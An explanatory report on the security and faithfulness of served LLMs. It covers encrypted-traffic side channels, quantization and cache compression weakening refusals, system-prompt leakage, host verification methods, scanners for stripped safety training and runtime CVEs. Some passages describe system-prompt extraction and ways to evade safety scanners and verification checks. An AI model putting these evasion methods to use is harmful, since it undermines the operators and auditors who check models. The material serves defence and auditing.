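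In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether these patterns reveal what a conversation is about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercially hosted models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations using only the sizes and timing of the encrypted data, and tested them on wordings the classifiers had not seen.

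McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers by AUPRC, which reflects both the share of target conversations a classifier finds and the share of its flags that are correct. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 per cent. They also projected the results to a network where only about one conversation in 10,000 is on the target topic. For 17 models, the classifier would find a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms.

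The test set is too small to give that projection much support. If one conversation in 10,000 is a target, finding a fifth of the targets yields 0.2 correct flags per 10,000 conversations. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on 11,716 Quora questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 in 11,716, or 2.6 per 10,000. In that case, only 7 per cent of its flags would be correct. But a government that watched the same person for months could combine many weak signals, so the threat remains serious for someone like a journalist in a repressive country.

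Speculative decoding adds to the leak. When the draft model predicts several tokens correctly, they leave the server together, so an observer can also tell from packet sizes which parts of an answer were easy to predict. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the abstract of a study that tested this on research prototypes and vLLM. With EAGLE, a widely used kind of draft model, an observer could identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent with 77.6 per cent accuracy at a temperature of 0.3. Accuracy fell to 24 per cent at a temperature of 1, still far above the 2 per cent expected from guessing.

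McDonald and Bar Or tried three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, which proved unusually hard to protect.

| Countermeasure | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Insert dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

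For most of the other models tested, sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk. An operator who already holds back text in pieces of 20 tokens for a guard model therefore gets some of this protection without any extra work. Some risk remains, since Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18 tokens at a time and the best classifier still scored 84 per cent.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced countermeasures in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. According to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI now adds an "obfuscation" field containing random text of varying length to each streamed piece. Microsoft's Azure service does the same, and Mistral uses a similar field called "p". Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure too small to matter in practice. The classifier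 still reached an AUPRC of 92.9 per cent after padding, but nearly half the test conversations were on the target topic, and it would do much worse where the topic is rare.

Padding has to happen before encryption, so only the operator of the API server or gateway can add it. Microsoft advises worried users to choose a provider that has added padding, use a VPN or turn off streaming. Without streaming, an observer sees roughly how long the whole answer is and how long it took, but not the size of each token.

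## Whether the served model behaves like the tested one

A developer usually tests an open-weight model for safety on its own servers, with the full 16-bit weights, its own chat template and its own sampling settings. Everyone who downloads the model then relies on the results, assuming that it behaves the same way wherever it runs. If the university reads that a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests, it will expect the same of its own copy, even if that copy has four-bit weights and runs in a different runtime. Each difference between the tested copy and the served one can change how the model behaves, some much more easily than others.

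### Quantized weights

Quantization is very common, but studies disagree about whether low-bit models refuse less, refuse more, or hardly change. To find out why, Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three chat models of three to four billion parameters with their four-bit copies. Each model and its copy answered the same prompts, and a language model judged whether the answers complied.

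On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45 per cent at full precision, and its four-bit copy complied with 34.8 per cent. The copy no longer complied with 54 prompts that the original had complied with, but it did comply with 13 that the original had not. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests with jailbreak-like wording, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

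Qwen2.5-3B got worse in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. The share of replies that went on to harmful content rose from 18 to 24.2 per cent. Kaya's own labels for a sample of the replies gave a larger increase, 19 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test, nor did any model at eight bits.

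A four-bit copy is the original model plus a small rounding error in every weight. To test whether any errors of that size would have the same effect, Kaya made six more copies of both affected models by shuffling the real errors or replacing them with random noise. The average effect across these copies was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors tended to reverse the change in behaviour, and doubling them nearly doubled it. The direction of the change therefore depends on the particular rounding errors and can't be predicted from the number of bits.

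A common check on a quantized model is to measure how well it predicts ordinary text, but this can miss a change in how often it refuses requests. When Kaya added only half of the real rounding error to Llama, its predictions were almost as good as before, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared more formats in six models of up to about seven billion parameters. The table shows the largest change in refusals for any one model and how many builds Kadadekar rejected after safety tests. AWQ and GPTQ are four-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values.

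| Format | Largest change in refusals (points) | Builds rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (GGUF) | 2.6 | 0 of 4 |
| Q6_K (GGUF) | 1.8 | 0 of 6 |
| Q5_K_M (GGUF) | 2.7 | 0 of 6 |
| Q4_K_M (GGUF) | 2.7 | 1 of 6 |
| Q3_K_S (GGUF) | 8.2 | 1 of 6 |
| Q2_K (GGUF) | 16.4 | 3 of 6 |
| AWQ | 56.8 | 4 of 5 |
| GPTQ | 51.4 | 5 of 6 |

In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, refusals fell by at least 10 points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved. The worst was a GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, which lost 68 points on a separate count of direct refusals. Its answers also became more similar to the reference answers, so an operator who tested only quality would have approved it.

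AWQ and GPTQ don't always weaken refusals. Kadadekar's GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B refused harmful requests 21 percentage points less often than the original, but Kaya's GPTQ build of the same model complied with jailbreak prompts 5 points less often than the original. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Each build also has its own rounding errors, so two builds of the same model can behave differently even when made with the same method. The evidence on Q4_K_M, a popular format for llama.cpp, is more consistent. Kaya found no significant shift in either of the two models tested with it.

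Averages across models can hide large changes in individual ones. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), models refused an average of 18.6 per cent of harmless requests at 16 bits and 19.1 per cent at four bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Operators should therefore use eight bits where memory allows, and test each four-bit build against its original. The test takes little compute. With 400 prompts and answers of up to 128 tokens, as in Kaya's study, each version generates at most 51,200 tokens. The OPT-13B server from the earlier example would generate that many in less than half a minute, not counting the time to judge the answers.

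### Compressed caches

A runtime can also save memory by compressing the KV cache, by storing keys and values with fewer bits or discarding the ones for tokens that seem unimportant. The weights stay the same, but the model works from an incomplete record of the conversation.

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) tested system prompts, the instructions that an operator puts before the user's messages. Each contained a directive, which told the model how to answer, and a defence, which told it not to reveal its instructions. In the university's system prompt, for example, the directive might be to answer in short paragraphs. When the researchers compressed only the system prompt, models kept following the directive even at very high compression, but the defence soon failed as compression increased, and they revealed the prompt.

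The leak was worst at intermediate compression. At very high compression, the models revealed less because they had lost the text they were supposed to protect. An operator who tested only light and extreme settings could wrongly conclude that the defence worked. This matters for safety because many operators also put rules about forbidden subjects in the system prompt. A server can lose one of these rules while its answers still have the right tone and format, so the operator has to test the rule itself at the compression level the server will use.

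### The wrong chat template

A mistake in the chat template can do more damage than quantization. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 in vLLM, using Moonshot's set of 4,000 test requests. The model made 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service.

The main cause was a missing marker at the end of the prompt, which a chat template normally adds to open the assistant's turn. As a security precaution, vLLM passes a template only the options that the template's code explicitly declares, and Kimi's code had not declared the option that adds this marker. The prompt therefore stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. vLLM also converted empty text in earlier messages into a list, and the template then printed the list's code into the prompt. Finally, vLLM discarded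 some valid tool calls because their identifiers had an unexpected format.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007, but 318 calls still failed validation. Some failed because the model called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was not on the current request's list. Moonshot's own service prevents this by masking the tokens for any unlisted tool, which vLLM did not do at the time. An agent could therefore call a forbidden tool when the model ran on vLLM, but not when it ran on Moonshot's service.

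These tests counted only tool calls, but refusals probably become less reliable too. Earlier research that Kaya cites found that whether a model refuses depends mainly on the first few tokens of its reply. If the template doesn't mark where the reply begins, the developer probably never trained or tested the model for that situation.

Someone can also alter a template on purpose, for example to add a hidden system prompt that tells the model to recommend a product. The weights would still match the developer's, so comparing weights alone would not detect the change.

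### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Even with the same weights and template, a server may answer the same prompt differently from one minute to the next. This can happen even at a temperature of zero, where the sampler always picks the most likely token, because computers round the result of each addition, which makes a sum depend on the order of its terms.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008 rounds to 1,010:

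(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010.

A model's activations come from sums of thousands of terms, and the order of addition depends on the batch size. In a large batch, the GPU can keep all its cores busy by giving each core complete sums. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the GPU may split each sum between several cores and add up the partial results. This can change the rounding, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server, even though no information passes between users. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names prefix caching as another cause.

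In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect. The company prompted a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can diverge, because each token depends on the ones before it.

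Such differences can also change whether a model refuses. When Kaya compared eight-bit models with their originals, the verdict on whether an answer was harmful changed for 3 to 10 per cent of prompts, depending on the model, but about as many answers became harmful as became harmless. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that a host has altered a model, and an operator who investigates a harmful answer may be unable to reproduce it.

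Thinking Machines solved the problem with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers generated with them were identical. The kernels slow generation, though. In a speed test, an eight-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with better attention code.

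vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode of its own. It fixes the order of additions and turns off some optimisations. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as still in beta, and warns that it may reduce performance without saying by how much. Early versions did not always work. In December 2025, Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, reported that none of the small models they tested on vLLM's first implementation was batch invariant. Later, monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, traced an intermittent failure on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs, where turning on speculative decoding sometimes changed the answer.

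Batch invariance helps an evaluator repeat a test exactly, but only on the same hardware and software. A different type of GPU may still add the numbers in a different order, so someone checking a remote host can't count on getting the same text by repeating a request on their own machine.

### Differences between hosts of the same model

Customers of third-party hosts experience all these changes at once, usually without knowing which ones apply. Moonshot began to measure the combined effect after users complained that Kimi worked worse on some hosts than on Moonshot's service. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of requests to a host and compares when the model calls tools, and the arguments it uses, to its behavior on the official service.

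*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) noted that some hosts of Kimi K2 reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity with the official service. Even two honest services don't agree perfectly, though. In November 2025 results for a later model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* listed Moonshot's own faster service as at least 73 per cent similar to its main one. In the same test, the host Fireworks called tools less often than the main service (1,703 calls against 1,958) but just as correctly, since every call was valid.

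Moonshot AI later expanded the project to six checks. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that wrong sampling settings caused a large share of the unusual benchmark scores users reported. Moonshot's service now prevents this by enforcing a temperature of 1 in the model's thinking mode. The other checks cover image input, tool calls, coding and long mathematical answers, where errors from quantization or a faulty cache can build up. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

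None of the six checks measures refusals. A host could pass them all with a build like the ones Kadadekar found, which answered ordinary questions well and refused far fewer harmful ones. Moonshot could fix this with little extra work by adding a few hundred harmful prompts and publishing each host's refusal rate beside its other scores.

Developers can also make mistakes on their own servers. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at Anthropic in 2025 that stopped the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens. Claude sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters, and the fault went unnoticed for weeks.

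### Checking a host against a trusted copy

Benchmarks can show that a host's answers are worse, but a more direct check is to run the same open-weight model on trusted hardware and compare the calculations. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host records a fingerprint of the model's activations along with the answer. For one token in every 32, it packs the 128 largest activations in the last layer into 258 bytes. The checker then runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares its activations with the fingerprint. This takes a single prefill, so it is much faster than generating the answer.

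The method uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. A computer stores each activation in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent that gives its rough size and digits that give its precise value. The main test counts how many of the 128 exponents differ, and more than 38 is a failure. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention code differed in at most 28. When Ong and colleagues added a hidden instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 exponents differed, and when they used a different model, at least 125 did.

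Ong and colleagues had no false alarms, but their comparison of GPUs used 400 prompts on each of three models, so the true rate in that setting could still be as high as about 3 in 1,200, or 0.25 per cent. Their method does not reliably distinguish eight-bit from 16-bit calculations, and it may miss slight fine-tuning or a small change to the prompt. It also can't establish that the advertised model wrote the answer. A host could generate the text with a cheaper model, then run the advertised one once over the finished text to produce a valid fingerprint.

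A checker can examine a random sample of answers instead of all of them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used TOPLOC to audit computers run by strangers, with checks up to 100 times as fast as generation. The project could check only a sample because the strangers did not know which answers it would choose. If a checker examines 1 per cent of answers at random, a host that cheats on 1,000 answers has about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99^1000) of escaping every check.

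Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, also checks the sampler, and the host needs to provide nothing except the answer. It relies on Gumbel-max sampling, which vLLM uses with or without a watermark. For each possible token i, the sampler calculates

total_i = z_i + T × g_i,

where z_i is the logit, T is the temperature and g_i is a random number generated from a seed. It then picks the token with the highest total. If the host and the checker use the same seed, they get the same random numbers, so only differences in the logits can lead to different tokens. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of the tokens matched.

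When the tokens differ, a larger gap between the checker's totals for them is more suspicious. Suppose the checker's totals for the next word in Ana's story are 5.2 for "overcast", 5.1 for "windy" and 1.0 for "wet". If the host wrote "windy", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If it wrote "wet", the gap is 4.2, which suggests different weights or settings. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens.

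Karvonen and colleagues scored their methods only at thresholds that flag at most 1 per cent of honest samples. Token-DiFR detected four-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but needed between 1,000 and 5,000 to detect an eight-bit KV cache. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations. It needed two tokens to detect four-bit weights but, like TOPLOC, can't check the sampler. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, someone who checked 100 honest hosts would wrongly flag about one, so they should retest any flagged host before publicly accusing it.

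A simpler check, which needs no shared seed, measures how likely the host's tokens are, on average, according to the trusted model. But a host with four-bit weights can adjust the temperature until the average looks right. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the simpler check did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the four-bit weights.

Customers can already use Token-DiFR with many hosts by asking for answers at a temperature of zero, where the random numbers have no effect. This check finds honest mistakes, but a dishonest host could run the full model for those requests and a cheaper one for everything else. To check ordinary requests, customers need the host to accept a seed and explain how its sampler works. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested the method with speculative decoding, and small changes are harder to detect when the host and the checker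 use different GPUs. All these methods need the weights, so outsiders can't use them to check Claude or GPT.

A mismatch shows that something differs, but not that the model has become less safe. A check for quantization would probably flag Kaya's four-bit copy of Qwen3-4B, although the copy's refusals hardly changed.

A match doesn't prove that a safety filter was running either. If Ana asks a harmless question and the university's guard model lets the answer through, the text and activations are the same as they would be without the guard model. To check for a filter, an outsider has to either send something it should block or rely on hardware attestation, in which the processor certifies what software it has loaded.

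### Detecting altered safety training

Comparing a hosted model with a trusted copy is useful only if the copy is sound. Public sites offer thousands of modified models with weakened or removed safety training, some under names close to the original's. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a scanner that checks a model's activations for such changes without generating any text.

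The scanner gives the model 16 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build a bomb and how to build a birdhouse. It finds the direction in the activations that best separates the two groups and calculates

separation = (m_harmful − m_harmless) / s,

where the two m values are the groups' average positions along that direction and s is their typical spread. A separation above 3.5 counts as a pass. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.67, and a version from which someone had removed the direction associated with refusal scored 3.33. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on an A100. Four-bit quantization changed the scores by at most 4.4 per cent, which fits with its small effect on probes.

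Messenger tested 14 models, setting the thresholds each time without the model under test, and classified 71 per cent of them correctly. The scanner flagged one of the seven models with ordinary safety training, a false-alarm rate of 14 per cent. That model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, complied with 95 per cent of a set of harmful prompts, so the warning was arguably justified. The scanner missed two of the seven models with missing or altered safety training. These rates are very rough because the test covered so few models. The scores are also imprecise because 16 pairs are a small sample. For 62 per cent of the measurements, the margin of error included the pass mark.

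One of the two missed models was a version of Gemma whose maker had rotated the refusal direction while leaving the groups well separated. If the scanner has a trusted copy of the original, it can catch this by comparing the two models' refusal directions. The other was DarkIdol, a fine-tuned Llama that complied with nearly every harmful request even though its separation and direction looked normal. Messenger considers this kind of change undetectable from the activations the scanner reads.

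Asking DarkIdol harmful questions exposed it at once. The test used 20 prompts and took two to three minutes per model. But the prompts came from a public collection, so someone who expected the test could train a model to refuse those prompts and comply with other harmful ones.

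## Security flaws in runtimes and model files

A malicious model file can attack the program that loads it, and so can a user's request or a message from another machine. These attacks can undo most of the safeguards described so far. An attacker who runs their own code inside the university's vLLM server can read Ana's prompts, lift a token ban, disable the probes and delete the server's logs.

A trust boundary is a point where a program receives and acts on data from someone the operator has no reason to trust. A runtime has such a boundary wherever it parses model files, accepts requests, passes messages between its own components, or runs templates or code that come with a model. Researchers reported serious flaws at all four in 2026.

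| Flaw | What crosses the boundary | Worst effect | Affected versions | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 | Model file | Leaks the server's memory | Before 0.17.1 | Fixed, February 2026 |
| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-43631 and CVE-2026-43632 | Request | Takeover of the server | Builds since December 2025 | Unpatched on 1 June 2026 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-116177 | Request | Uses up the server's memory | 0.10.2 to 0.24.x | Fixed in 0.25.0 |
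| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | Internal message | Takeover of the cache server | 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 | Fixed in 0.5.6, October 2026 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-5760 | Template in a model | Takeover of the server | Before 0.5.11 | Fixed in 0.5.11 |

Security researchers score the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10 and call scores of 9 or higher critical. For flaws like these, the score assumes that an attacker can reach the affected program, so a flaw rated 9.8 may be urgent on one server but harmless on another where attackers can't reach the program.

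### Model files

Ollama's loader for GGUF files contained an out-of-bounds read that an attacker could exploit without logging in. In this type of error, a program reads past the end of the memory that holds a piece of data. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the data exposed on an Ollama server could include system prompts, API keys and other users' conversations. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), by Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, rates it 9.1.

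Ollama released the fix on 25 February, ten weeks before Cyera announced the flaw on 5 May, so users who updated promptly were protected from it by the time it became public. But Ollama's Windows updater had unpatched flaws in May, and NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off automatic updates, which meant they would have to install later fixes by hand.

A GGUF file should contain only data and a template, so an attacker can exploit the data only through a bug in the program that reads it. Older PyTorch model files are more dangerous because they use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle can contain instructions that Python carries out while it rebuilds the objects, so loading the file may run an attacker's code. Developers now mostly publish weights as safetensors files, which hold only data and so avoid the danger from pickle, though an attacker could still exploit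 a bug in the parser.

### Ten flaws in llama.cpp

In August 2026, two researchers at Cyera published ten flaws in llama.cpp (Tokarev and Itach, 2026, *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*). They looked for places where the program manages memory manually while depending on outside input. They examined the code that reads GGUF files, the HTTP server, and the code that connects the library to Android apps.

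For the server and the Android code, they first wrote down the normal order of events, from loading a model to releasing its memory. They then split those events between two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, and looked for a moment when one thread could release memory that the other still needed. Programmers call this error a use-after-free. An attacker who puts their own data in the released memory may be able to control what the program does next.

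The two most serious flaws in the server are of this kind. Both score 9.2 on the current version of the severity scale and 8.1 on the previous one, and both affect only servers set to unload the model after a period of inactivity. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631*, an attacker could run code on the server without logging in, but the attack depends on precise timing.

Nobody has published a complete takeover using these two flaws. Tokarev and Itach got the server to read from an address they controlled in about one attempt in 100, but went no further. To run code, they would also have had to get past address randomisation, which hides where programs sit in memory, so the severity score describes a plausible worst case.

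Tokarev and Itach gained control of an Android app built on the project's old sample code. The maintainers replaced that sample in December 2025, but Tokarev and Itach consider the flaw only partly fixed because other code in the same app could still cause a similar clash. Many developers had copied the sample into their own apps, and those copies stay vulnerable until each developer replaces them.

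When the researchers checked again on 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched, including both use-after-free flaws in the server. They published their own patches for all five.

### Requests that stop the service

A flaw that exhausts memory or crashes the engine is less serious than a takeover, but on a shared server it affects every user at once. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reported a memory flaw in vLLM's support for Nemotron-VL, an NVIDIA model that reads images as well as text. An attacker could use up the server's memory without logging in. vLLM had reached version 0.30.0 by 22 September, so the fix in 0.25.0 was at least a month old when Ferris wrote on 26 October.

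Requiring a login does not prevent all such attacks, because another vLLM flaw let an authenticated customer put unlimited work into a single request. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions from 0.19.0 until 0.26.0 as affected. The university's gateway would record which student sent the request, but a limit of 60 requests a minute would not stop it.

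Features that make serving faster or safer can also cause crashes. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234*, an error in vLLM's speculative decoding could stop the service for all clients until someone restarted the engine worker. vLLM also uses strings called cache salts to keep tenants' cached prompts apart. Before version 0.30.0, some invalid salts could crash the engine if it was using a particular connection to LMCache.

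A crash can also disable a safeguard. If the university runs its guard model in vLLM too, anyone who crashes that model disables the filter, unless the gateway blocks unchecked answers.

### Messages between components

LMCache is an open-source program that stores KV caches outside the engine so that several vLLM servers can share them. It can run as a separate server that receives messages from the engines' worker processes. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that a single message could make that server run an attacker's code. The security company JFrog found the flaw and rated it 9.8 for servers that other machines can reach.

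The messages could contain pickled data, and LMCache did not check who had sent them. LMCache ran as root in its official container images, so an attacker would have had full control inside the container.

By default, LMCache's server accepts connections only from its own machine. Operators who share a cache between machines have to change that setting, and LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system for running programs on groups of machines, made the server accept connections on every network interface. An operator who followed the example could therefore leave the server exposed.

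JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October 2026, when no fixed version existed. By 16 October, OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed version 0.5.6 as the fix. In that version, the developers replaced pickle with a format that allows only approved types of data, restricted the example deployments to the local machine and stopped running the containers as root.

vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four more flaws published on the same day, all of which come from network services that require no login. The most serious, rated 9.3, also lets an attacker run code. Another lets an attacker read stored credentials, delete cached data and change the quotas that divide the cache between tenants. All four affect versions up to 0.5.5.

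The same mistake has appeared in many runtimes. Cyberwarzone reports that researchers at Oligo Security found unsafe use of pickle copied between projects, with flaws in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. They called the pattern ShadowMQ. Orca Security then found three flaws involving pickle in SGLang, two of which let an attacker take control without logging in if the operator had exposed certain features to the network. Cullen, who coordinated the disclosure at CERT/CC, a US centre that handles reports of software flaws, gives version 0.5.10 as the fix.

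LMDeploy, another serving runtime, checked the type of each message only after decoding it with pickle. The check came too late because pickle can run code contained in a message while decoding it. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* rates the flaw 9.3 and lists versions from 0.9.2 until 0.16.0 as affected.

### Templates and code that come with a model

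Developers usually write chat templates in Jinja, a language for inserting values into text, and the runtime executes them as small programs. Jinja code can reach the rest of Python, so runtimes are supposed to execute templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks this.

SGLang's reranking feature, which sorts documents by how well they match a query, rendered model templates without a sandbox. CERT/CC (2026) warned that a model with a malicious template could run code on the server. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10. The Hacker News (2026) reported that SGLang's maintainers had not sent CERT/CC a response or a patch when it published the warning in April. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* now lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

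The high score seems reasonable even though the attack works only if the operator installs the malicious model, because operators often download quantized copies prepared by strangers and few read the template first. A warning about such templates had been public for some time. A Python package built on llama.cpp had the same kind of flaw in 2024, rated 9.7, and vLLM fixed a milder one, rated 6.5, in late 2025.

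Some models also come with Python code for an unusual architecture. If the operator allows it, the runtime executes that code with its own privileges, so an attacker needs neither a parser bug nor a missing sandbox. vLLM's endpoint plugins, which add functions to the API server, require the same trust. vLLM loads them only if the operator names them, but according to vLLM, a malicious or faulty plugin can silently replace a standard endpoint, such as the one for chat.

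### Why fast runtimes keep having these flaws

llama.cpp is written in C and C++, which compile to native code, the instructions that a processor executes directly. These languages let programmers decide exactly when to reserve and release memory, which helps a laptop run a model that barely fits. They don't check automatically that a program stays within its memory or has finished with it. Many other languages do, but the checks take time, and automatic clean-up can cause pauses.

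Another reason to leave internal channels unprotected is that encryption can slow them down. Suppose two machines are connected by a link that carries 50 GB a second, and one processor core can encrypt 5 GB a second. A conversation that fills OPT-13B's context window has 1.7 GB of cached keys and values. Sending them takes 34 milliseconds without encryption, but 340 milliseconds if a single core encrypts them. More cores would reduce the delay but cost the operator more.

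vLLM relies on PyTorch for much of its communication between machines. In PyTorch's design, these messages are unencrypted, the receiver accepts connections from anywhere, and there is no authorisation "for performance reasons". PyTorch may open one of these channels on all network interfaces even when vLLM runs on a single machine. vLLM therefore tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network and block outside access to every port except the API server's.

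Speed is a weaker reason to use pickle for short control messages, such as a request to free part of a cache, because a safer format would add little delay to a message of a few hundred bytes. Developers probably choose pickle because it can send almost any Python object with one line of code. ShadowMQ suggests that they also copy working code from each other, including its flaws.

### What internet scans can count

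An attacker on the internet can exploit most of these flaws only on servers that accept outside connections, so researchers scan the internet to count them. In January 2026, the security research groups SentinelLABS and Censys reported that they had observed about 175,000 Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. In May, Cyera estimated that about 300,000 were exposed. The two figures may use different counting methods, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of growth.

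A scanner typically sends a harmless query to many internet addresses and records which ones reply as an Ollama server would. If a home computer gets a new address every month, a scan that counts addresses may record it about ten times in 293 days. A one-day scan avoids most of this double counting but misses laptops that are switched off that day.

Some of the servers may be decoys set up by researchers, and an address rarely reveals who owns a server or what it is for. Cyera's figure includes servers that their owners had already updated, so it is an upper limit on how many of them were vulnerable. Scans also miss servers that only people inside an organisation can reach, such as an unprotected vLLM server that any of the university's students can connect to, but only from the campus network.

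Even a server that accepts connections only from its own machine may be open to attack, because a web browser on that machine can sometimes reach it. Ray, a framework for spreading machine-learning work over many computers, had a flaw of this kind with a severity rating of 9.4. In August 2026, nine months after the flaw was disclosed, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that attackers were using it and gave federal agencies three days to install the fix, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026).

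Wiz, a cloud security company, tested whether it could get into the servers it found running LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that 294 of 3,074 gateways, or 9.6 per cent, accepted the example administrator key. Anyone who uses that key can obtain the owner's keys for commercial providers. This is much stronger evidence of danger than a count of servers that reply, although it covers only gateways visible on the internet.

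*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) also describes a flaw in LiteLLM's guardrails, which filter prompts and answers. Administrators can write their own filters in code, and Wiz found that someone with administrator access could use this to run any code as root. On a gateway that accepted the example key, a stranger could therefore use the guardrails to take control of the machine.

### Stolen computing time

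An intruder may only want to use the model at the owner's expense. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, and Shriki describes it as the usual concern with exposed gateways. Through a gateway, the intruder can run up bills with commercial providers. On a server with its own GPU, the intruder takes capacity from other users. Someone who kept 12 of the 48 places on the OPT-13B server busy all day would get about 40 million tokens (12 × 39 × 86,400).

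Pillar Security reported in January 2026 that its decoy servers had recorded 35,000 attack sessions in about 40 days. It linked the campaign to a marketplace that resold access to other people's AI systems. Attacks on decoys are good evidence that thieves are searching for exposed servers, but they don't show how much computing time real owners lost. The case Anthropic described has a documented victim, a company whose API key criminals used for about three weeks.

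The lack of accountability may be a bigger safety problem than the lost computing time. An exposed Ollama server often has no filter and nobody reviewing its use, and its owner never agreed to serve the person using it. If that person uses it to write malware, any records point to the owner first.

### Who should prevent the attacks

llama.cpp's maintainers accept vulnerability reports only for listed parts of the project. These include the core library, the GGUF code and most of the server, but not experimental features or anything the maintainers don't recommend for untrusted environments. The maintainers also exclude any problem covered by their advice on secure use. The llama.cpp project narrowed its definition of a vulnerability on 11 January 2026.

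The maintainers have good reason to limit their work. Volunteers handle the reports and ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. They require a working demonstration and reject reports written entirely by AI. Wiz used Anthropic's Claude Code to search LiteLLM's code for flaws, and as more people do the same, the number of reports will probably grow faster than the time volunteers have to handle them.

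Tokarev and Itach object that this leaves real flaws unfixed. They reported a flaw in the core library in July 2025, and the maintainers closed the report without a fix on 5 January 2026. The Android reports arrived two days later, and the maintainers closed them the same day because the sample code had already changed. Around May, the maintainers also closed the report about one of the server flaws without a fix. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, had not assigned numbers to the flaws after months of requests, so the researchers got them from the company VulnCheck instead.

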